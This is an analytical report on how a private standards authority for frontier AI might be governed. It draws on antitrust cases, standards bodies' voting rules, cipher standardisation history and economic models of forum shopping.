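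The argument against developer funding comes from credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Developers that paid for the authority's standards would have similar influence even if they never asked for a particular clause, because the authority's staff would know who could cut the budget. The September plan seems to have this problem, unless the founders find a foundation or a government to pay for the specifications.

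The Council also warned that a body receiving every developer's models before release, unlike one overseeing brokers, would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Some of its findings might need to be classified, and a private authority would have to protect them without the security services' legal powers. The Council also expects allied governments to be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding decide what counts as safe.

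Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes an independent standards board and a profession of auditors instead of a regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that, following a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A FINRA for AI would too if a federal official supervised it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives some support to this concern, as it said in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

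Gadinis takes his model from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded an international committee to write accounting standards, and it operated as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

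Accounting offers the best available example of an industry club becoming independent, but the change took 28 years and a powerful regulator that could withhold something the club wanted. No government has yet put that kind of pressure on the AI companies' plan. Accounting also shows that auditors need supervision. After the energy company Enron collapsed even though an auditor had approved its accounts, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect audit firms.

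### The December deadlines and the rival routes

The White House has started using auditors before anyone has written a common standard for them to apply. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord in September. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

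The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards, and each company will write its own standards. Auditors could approve the controls at two companies even if one had set itself a much lower minimum. The planned authority could fix this by writing one standard for all six companies and certifying the auditors. But Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed a new regulator, would have to accept rules from an authority founded by three other signatories.

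On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called instead for mandatory tests before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

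The call creates no legal duty, and it doesn't include the US or China, where most frontier developers are based. It still matters to the planned authority because the governments behind it have stated minimum requirements that a voluntary scheme wouldn't meet. The EU can already enforce rules on any company that sells models in its market.

Congress could also act before the companies do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. None has passed, and most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months. A private authority might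 set standards in the meantime, and these could become the first draft of the federal ones.

### Steel makers and plastic pipes

Two US Supreme Court cases show what can go wrong when competitors control a private safety code. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to allow its product too, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

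Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, organised the opposition. Allied and other steel companies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied's 155 recruits included staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the steel side would have had 164 votes without them.

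The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. A jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule, and also found that it had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still held the company liable for subverting the process and set the damages at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

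Allied argued that it had only been lobbying, since legislatures routinely adopted the code. US antitrust law doesn't punish companies for asking a legislature to pass a law that hurts their competitors. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two, because the association's members were private parties with a financial interest in the outcome and weren't accountable to the public as legislators are. Companies may argue for a safety rule with evidence, but they risk liability if they fill the deciding body with people who share their interest in excluding a competitor.

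If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held all the votes from the start, they wouldn't need to recruit anybody to outvote a rival like Cohere. Their sincere concern about open-weight models wouldn't necessarily protect them from antitrust liability, since Allied's concern about plastic didn't protect it.

### A letter about a boiler

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned two officials of a standards body who helped one company damage another without any vote. The society (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer in 1971 with a version that included a time delay.

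John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter in which McDonnell & Miller asked whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's office passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the answer himself. The answer, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such a device didn't comply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

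Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME said that the code didn't forbid time delays, but many customers stayed wary. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, 6–3. ASME had given the two men the authority that made their letter believable, though it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that standards bodies are best placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would encourage them to do so.

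A frontier AI authority would have to answer many questions about how its standards apply. An auditor might ask whether one company's new method of testing for biological risks meets the standard, and the people best able to answer may work for its rivals, such as OpenAI or Google. A hasty or self-serving answer could drive away the company's customers, and the authority could be liable even if its board knew nothing about the answer.

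### What antitrust law would ask of the authority

Antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from agreeing on safety standards. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition, and they look closely at the process that produced it. The two cases suggest that the founders should not hold a majority of the votes, and that employees should stay out of decisions about their employer's rivals. The authority should also publish its interpretations with reasons, and let a company that fails an assessment appeal to people with no stake in the result.

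Under a 2004 federal law, standards bodies that notify the government face only actual damages in an antitrust suit, not triple damages. To qualify, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. An authority that only three developers could join would have difficulty showing openness or a balance of interests. The protection also doesn't extend to the companies taking part, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still risk triple damages.

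Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. This function might matter most for safety, but it also carries the most legal risk, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products looks much more like a cartel than an agreement on how to test them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

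FINRA has some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it, and courts have let securities law override antitrust law where the two conflict. The AI companies have dropped federal oversight from their plan, which probably makes their authority easier to set up but also more vulnerable to lawsuits. They would need an exemption from Congress, or at least close government supervision under a new law, before they could safely agree to slow down together.

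## Voting, cost, speed and industry influence compared

The seven venues differ a great deal in who decides and very little in what they have required of frontier models.

| Venue | Who votes | Approval | Cost of taking part | Time | Drafts and minutes | Legal force | Frontier requirements so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | 55% of members voting, with 65% of the population | Free or a yearly fee, by country | 3 years 5 months from request to legal effect (first AI standard) | Draft open at enquiry; minutes closed | Presumption of conformity once cited | None |
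| ETSI | Members, weighted by turnover; national bodies for European Standards | 71% of weighted votes | €2,100 to €162,450 a year | 20 months for the AI security standard, from a British draft | European Standards open at enquiry; other drafts mainly for members | None unless the Commission requested the standard | None; AI security only |
| ISO/IEC | One vote per country | Two thirds of participating members, with at most a quarter of all votes against | Varies by country, plus travel | 18 to 36 months | Drafts through national bodies; no list of experts' employers | None by itself; trade rules favour it | None |
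| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, one vote each | 75% of votes for or against | $68 to $306 a person or $4,200 to $16,000 an organisation, a year | Up to 4 years before an extension | Drafts on sale; minutes list affiliations | None by itself | None; related projects under way |
| NIST | Nobody; staff decide | No ballot | Free | 9 months (AI profile) to over 7½ years (post-quantum) | Drafts and comments public | AI guidance voluntary; supports a legal defence in Texas | Draft guidance without limits |
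| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; expert chairs write it | Commission and AI Board assess it | Free | Just over 9 months | Drafts public; workshop minutes promised to participants | Voluntary; evidence of compliance | Testing, security and release rules, with thresholds set by each company |
| Planned authority | Undecided | Undecided | Not reported | No launch reported by 6 December 2026 | Not reported | None | None |

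The Code of Practice, the only venue with requirements for frontier models, has no ballot. This may mean that ballots make such requirements harder to adopt, but the rules alone aren't enough to tell which of them lead to strong standards. Past disputes are better evidence, although they differ in more than one way, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single rule.

### Open and secret design

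More cases provide evidence about secrecy than about any other feature. Five secret ciphers turned out to be weaker than they looked: A5/1, A5/2, GEA-1, TEA1 and the end-to-end variant in a Sepura radio. Dual_EC_DRBG is a partial example because its algorithm was public but the origin of its constants was not. The open designs for comparison are AES, which nobody has broken in practice in 25 years, and NIST's post-quantum standards, which have a much shorter record.

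Three cases do not fit the pattern. GEA-2 and TEA2 were secret but have no known deliberate flaw, and WEP failed although IEEE developed it in open meetings.

The contrast between GEA-1 and GEA-2 suggests that export rules, more than secrecy, caused the weakness. Three of the five weak ciphers came from one committee working under similar export rules, so the five aren't independent pieces of evidence.

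Secrecy seems to have a clearer effect on how long a weakness lasts. Outsiders published breaks of the secret ciphers A5/2 after six years, A5/1 after about 11 and TEA1 after about 25, and demonstrated a break of GEA-1, also secret, after 13. Openly published standards drew criticism sooner. WEP's first public criticism came after about three years, and Dual_EC_DRBG's possible trapdoor was public knowledge a year after NIST published the standard. Popular systems attract more attackers, which could explain part of the gap, but the GSM phones that used A5/1 and A5/2 were also popular.

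### Packed votes

Steel companies recruited voters to pack the vote on plastic conduit, and Microsoft partners joined Sweden's committee just before it voted on OOXML. Neither group broke a rule by doing so. IEEE, which has a rule against dominance, suspended the 802.20 group and later counted one vote per organisation. These three cases fit the idea that rules against dominance help.

The NSA's ciphers, Simon and Speck, fit this pattern less well. ISO and IEC had no strong protection against a party packing a committee with its supporters when they considered the ciphers, but the NSA still lost. The lack of such a rule does harm only if someone can bring in enough supporters to control the vote, and the NSA couldn't.

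A rich opponent seems to need a rule to invoke in order to succeed. IEEE may have acted because Intel and Motorola, which had money and a competing technology, were complaining, but OOXML and the steel companies also had determined commercial opponents, who failed.

All three disputes are better evidence about fairness than about safety. OOXML is a file format, and the 802.20 dispute was between competing radio technologies. Only the conduit vote concerned a safety code, and the steel company's worries about plastic were partly sincere. None of the disputes shows that a packed vote lowered a safety baseline, though one plausibly could.

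### Speed and commercial conflict

NIST's generative AI profile and the EU Code each took about nine months. Both had a deadline and a small team that could settle the text itself, and nobody voted on either. A deadline or the lack of a vote doesn't guarantee speed, since JTC 21 missed two deadlines and AES took almost five years even though it had no ballot.

Speed is also a poor guide to quality. SAGE designed A5/2 in about five months. The AES teams spent much of their time attacking one another's ciphers, whereas the 802.20 group spent years fighting over whose technology would win. Attacks improve a standard in a way that rivalry usually doesn't, but an outsider sees only a late standard in both cases.

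*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measures the delay that rivalry causes at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and a working group's chair decides whether it has "rough consensus". The data cover 3,521 drafts from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was turning from an academic network into a business. The main analysis uses the 2,601 drafts that were revised at least once.

The IETF publishes standards and informational documents through the same process. The standards specify what companies should build, so they benefit some companies and hurt others. Companies have little reason to obstruct the informational documents. Slow chairs and hard engineering problems delay both kinds, so if only the standards take longer as more companies join a working group, the extra delay probably comes from commercial conflict.

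Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that came from companies and commercial networks, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". For each percentage point the ratio rose, a standard took 7.8 days longer relative to the other documents. The ratio grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days in a process that averaged 774 days. Other versions of this comparison gave about 5 to 12 days per point. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies had the most new products to protect.

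In his theoretical model, some delay is efficient because proposals improve in the meantime. Delay becomes excessive when members want their own technology to win and have no cheap way to compensate the losers.

The IETF's members still wanted a standard, because computers that can't exchange data are of little use. But a frontier developer that dislikes a safety requirement may prefer that the committee never finishes. Commercial conflict could therefore delay a frontier AI standard by more than Simcoe's estimate, though nobody has measured this.

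### Free entry and paid seats

Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists, but the share of its participants who came from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Open entry favors those with the strongest reason to take part, and in the 1990s those were companies with products to sell.

AES and the post-quantum competition are the two cases in which free entry clearly led to stronger standards, while WEP and Dual_EC_DRBG are evidence against its benefit. The competitions also rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, which may explain the difference better than the lack of a fee.

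There is less evidence on paying people to take part. The organisation that published EN 18286 gives some of the credit for it to EU-subsidised experts from ANEC, but that is only one case, and the credit comes from the standard's own publisher. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990) mentions that ASTM, a large private American standards body, paid consumer groups and others to help develop some of its standards.

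Any subsidy would have to close a large gap in the time participants can give. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. A grant that doubled those five hours would still leave a ratio of eight to one. Another interviewee thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. Some also warned that participants who come and go slow the committee down by reopening questions it had nearly settled. These are reasons to fund a few people for years instead of paying for many people to attend one meeting.

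Money may not buy bargaining power either. Simcoe found that standards with academic or non-profit authors took an extra three to six months, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in return for support. In the model in *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer, 2023), giving more control to a standard's users, the companies that implement it, first raises welfare and then lowers it.

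### A public authority's veto

Four cases suggest that a public authority can improve a private standard by threatening to reject or replace it. The SEC refused to recognise international accounting rules until the industry club that wrote them became an independent board. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management, and CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard closer to the law. Cheit describes the other two cases. After the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed its own rule on woodstoves, the share of stoves certified to the private standard rose dramatically. When the agency turned its attention to gas heaters, the private standard for them became stricter.

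The ciphers are a clear exception to this pattern. A veto protects the public only if its holder wants a strong standard, and the governments that influenced A5/2, TEA1 and Dual_EC_DRBG had their own reasons to want weak encryption.

A veto also works only if it withholds something valuable, as the SEC's did. A frontier developer that can sell its models without a certificate would lose little if it were refused one.

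The effect of the Commission's veto over the AI Act's standards is hard to isolate because Commission officials have also argued their case during drafting. Hennessy and Mügge report that the EU itself admits taking an exceptionally active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. A standard might improve because the Commission can reject it or because an official explained the problem in time. If the explanation matters more than the veto, a regulator that has a formal veto but takes no part in drafting would achieve less than the European case suggests.

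### The standards nobody writes about

All these counts rest on disputes that someone thought worth documenting, and they overrepresent famous failures. People give conference talks and write newspaper articles about a cipher that fails, but rarely about one that works for 30 years. The number of weak secret ciphers is therefore a poor guide to the share of secret ciphers that were weak. The count also omits weaknesses that nobody has found, which biases it in the opposite direction.

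Cheit complained in 1990 that the literature on private standards was "long on anecdotes but short on systematic analysis". The United States had about 32,000 private standards in 1983, and at least 1,000 of them had serious implications for the public. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had more than 500 safety standards in force, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973. The literature included books about the commission but only a few articles about Underwriters Laboratories, most of them by its own staff.

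To avoid relying on anecdotes, Cheit compared private and government standards for the same four hazards. He judged each standard by whether its benefits were real and reasonable for the cost.

| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Woodstoves | Reasonable | Too strict |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Fires in aircraft | Too strict | Too strict |
| Grain elevator explosions | Too lax | Reasonable |

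Only one of the four private standards was too lax. This is evidence against the idea that industry always weakens safety requirements, although four pairs of standards are a small sample and the verdicts are Cheit's own. He partly credits the engineers' professional habit of adding precautions freely when these cost little. He also thinks fear of lawsuits influenced the standards.

The same explanations are less encouraging for frontier AI. Stopping a release is one of the most expensive precautions a developer could take. Private bodies also seem to have been reluctant to address consumer misuse because they feared lawsuits, and misuse is a central concern with frontier models. Government agencies were more willing to set early deadlines, require unproven technology and override managers' discretion, and a strict frontier standard might have to do all three.

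The private bodies tended to step in early and keep revising their standards, whereas agencies often acted after a disaster and then left the standard alone. AI standards need the early action and continued revision that gave private bodies an advantage here.

Some private schemes have worked well despite being little known among standards scholars. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) credits private initiatives with a 97% fall in the number of dolphins killed worldwide. Governments also restricted harmful fishing methods, so the private schemes probably don't deserve all the credit. Still, companies accepted a costly rule to protect dolphins rather than their own customers.

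### How forum shopping works

When one standards committee refuses a proposal, its supporters can take it to another, as BITS did with its weaker version of TLS and the NSA did with its ciphers. Economists call this forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why a company doesn't simply go to the most lenient body.

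Their model has three stages.

1. A sponsor with a proposed standard chooses a venue. Everyone knows how far each venue favours sponsors over users.
2. The venue studies the proposal, learns how good it really is, and approves or rejects it.
3. Users can't see the quality themselves. They see the approval, consider how lenient the venue is, and adopt the standard if they expect to gain on average.

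Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be worth –6, –4, –2, 0, 2 or 4 to its users. The average is –1, so users won't adopt it without some evidence. The sponsor can choose among four venues.

| The venue approves anything worth at least | Chance of approval | Average value if approved | Do users adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in 6 | 2 | Yes |
| –2 | 4 in 6 | 1 | Yes |
| –4 | 5 in 6 | 0 | Yes, just |
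| –6 | 6 in 6 | –1 | No |

The sponsor picks the third venue because it is the most lenient one whose approval users will still believe. The first two are more trustworthy than the sponsor needs, and the fourth would approve everything, but its approval would persuade nobody. Two of the five values that the third venue would approve are harmful to users.

The sponsor can also make a concession, such as a cheaper patent licence. Suppose it earns 120 if users adopt the standard without a concession, and 95 if they adopt it with a concession that adds 1 to every value. The concession would make even the fourth venue believable, because the average would rise to 0. But the sponsor refuses, because 95 is less than the 100 (five sixths of 120) it can expect without the concession.

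Now suppose the proposal is weaker, so that every value is 2 lower. Without a concession, the most lenient believable venue approves three of the six values, and the sponsor can expect 60. With the concession, a venue that approves four of the six becomes believable, and the sponsor can expect about 63, so it makes the concession. Sponsors of weak proposals therefore concede more and go to tougher venues than sponsors of strong ones.

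*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) gives the general version. Users gain U = a + b + c from a proposal, where a is its known appeal, b its hidden quality and c the sponsor's concession. The venue approves the proposal if U + απ ≥ 0, where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the venue gives that profit. A venue with α = 0 considers only users' gains, and a higher α lets through more proposals that harm users.

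### The test on nearly 60 standards bodies

If the model is right, bodies that favour sponsors should demand fewer concessions from them. Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in computing, telecoms and electronics, using the rules in force in October 2002. The sample included ISO, IEEE, ETSI, CEN and the IETF. They took the rules from charters and websites, and filled gaps with a survey, emails and phone calls.

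A body got one point for each of four signs that it favoured sponsors: it was a special interest group, all its members were companies, it decided by simple majority, or it was founded after 1995. A second score measured the body's demands on sponsors, namely that they license patents free or on reasonable terms and accept binding settlement of disputes.

The scores for a body's friendliness to sponsors and for what it demands were negatively correlated (–0.53), as the model predicts. Friendliness accounts for about 28% of the variation in demands. For example, bodies with binding dispute settlement averaged 0.4 points for friendliness, against 1.6 for the others.

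A body's membership mattered more clearly than its voting threshold. When Chiao and colleagues tested the four signs together, only two were consistently significant: being a special interest group and having only companies as members. The association with majority voting was in the expected direction but too weak to rule out chance. For frontier AI, this is a reason to worry more about who may join a body than about whether it requires a 67%, 71% or 75% vote.

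The test compares rules at one moment, so it doesn't show that changing a body's membership would change its demands. The concessions concern patents and disputes, not safety. Chiao and colleagues call their way of adding up the four signs an imperfect approximation.

In *Competing Standard-Setting Organizations*, Wiegmann, Eggers and colleagues (2022) report a choice experiment with 141 standards professionals. They question the simplicity of the earlier approach, arguing that it describes standards bodies in a way that people in the field might not recognise. Companies also consider who else is a member, whom they already know and what they could learn. For example, a frontier developer might join a strict body because its engineers want to hear about rivals' test methods, a motive the original model leaves out.

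### Who wins at ISO and IEC

The forum-shopping model treats a standard as one sponsor's project, but at ISO and IEC companies must work through national committees, which hold the votes. How well those committees are organised may decide who wins. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied this with surveys of more than 2,000 firms in several countries and over 200 interviews, and summarise the results in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011).

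Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found in *The New Global Rulers* that European interests tend to prevail in product standards at ISO and IEC, while American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards. They attribute this to how well each side's domestic institutions fit the international ones. To have influence, a country's companies need to hear about a project early and agree on a position. European standards bodies help companies do this for products, and American institutions help them do it for finance. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the book's chapter on ISO and IEC, likewise argues that the procedures favor companies that get involved early and face no opposition at home.

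AICGS (2011), a research institute that studies German-American relations, reports American complaints that European countries vote as a block at ISO and IEC, where each country, including the United States, has one vote. Block voting could explain the result for products more simply than Büthe and Mattli's theory, but not the American success in accounting, which their theory also covers. Both explanations could be true, since countries that coordinate well can also vote together.

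The two big ISO/IEC disputes don't settle the matter, because both proposals were American and only Microsoft's succeeded.

If Büthe and Mattli are right, the first country to agree on a text at home will have a large advantage in setting frontier AI standards. The American project at INCITS on managing frontier risks could give the United States that advantage, which it has often lacked in product standards. But American developers disagree about open-weight models and about regulation itself, and the United States could lose its early advantage if they take those disagreements to SC 42.

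### Where the model fits frontier AI poorly

Lerner and Tirole assume that a sponsor can choose from a wide range of venues, but frontier AI has only a few, none clearly established. Chiao and colleagues show that the model's main prediction can fail or even reverse when there are few venues. A venue that favours sponsors may have to demand large concessions because nobody would believe its approval otherwise. Their data partly support this, since the link between sponsor-friendliness and concessions was weaker in fields with fewer standards bodies.

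This affects how outsiders should judge the authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan. The authority may well require outside auditors and prominent scientific advisers, but it could do so either because it is strict or because it needs them to make a lenient standard believable. Outsiders can better judge how strict it is by whether it ever rejects a model from one of its founders.

The developers are also few enough to create a venue together, a possibility missing from the basic model. A company that chooses a venue on its own risks losing trust to a rival that chooses a stricter one. If the leading developers all use the same venue, buyers have no stricter certificate to compare theirs with.

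A more basic difference is that the sponsor in the model needs a standards body's approval. A proposed Wi-Fi standard is worth little if nobody adopts it, but a language model works without a safety standard. A developer with willing customers can therefore often face the most lenient requirements by not going to a standards body.

The biggest problem is that the model assumes the users, whose distrust limits how lenient a venue can be, are also the people who suffer if the standard is bad. Someone who dies in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used it. Suppose that each version of the proposal in the first table also harms bystanders by 3. Users would still adopt anything the third venue approves, because their own average is still 0, but the average for everyone would be –3. Even the strictest venue in the table would do harm on average (2 – 3 = –1). A venue that counted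 everyone would approve only the version worth 4 to users, so the chance of approval would fall from five in six to one in six.

Enterprise TLS had this structure, since the customers of the organisations that adopted it bore the risk but had no say.

Buyers sometimes care about harm to others, as the dolphin case suggests. A hospital or a bank might refuse to buy from a developer known for recklessness. But the buyer would usually lose little if a model helped a stranger build a weapon, and it couldn't easily check whether a certificate covers that danger.

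Regulators and courts could take the place of the model's users, since they can give weight to bystanders' interests. Developers would then look for the most lenient standard that an official or a judge would accept. In Texas, for example, following a risk framework can give a company a legal defence, so a company that wants this defence has reason to choose the least demanding framework that a court will recognise.
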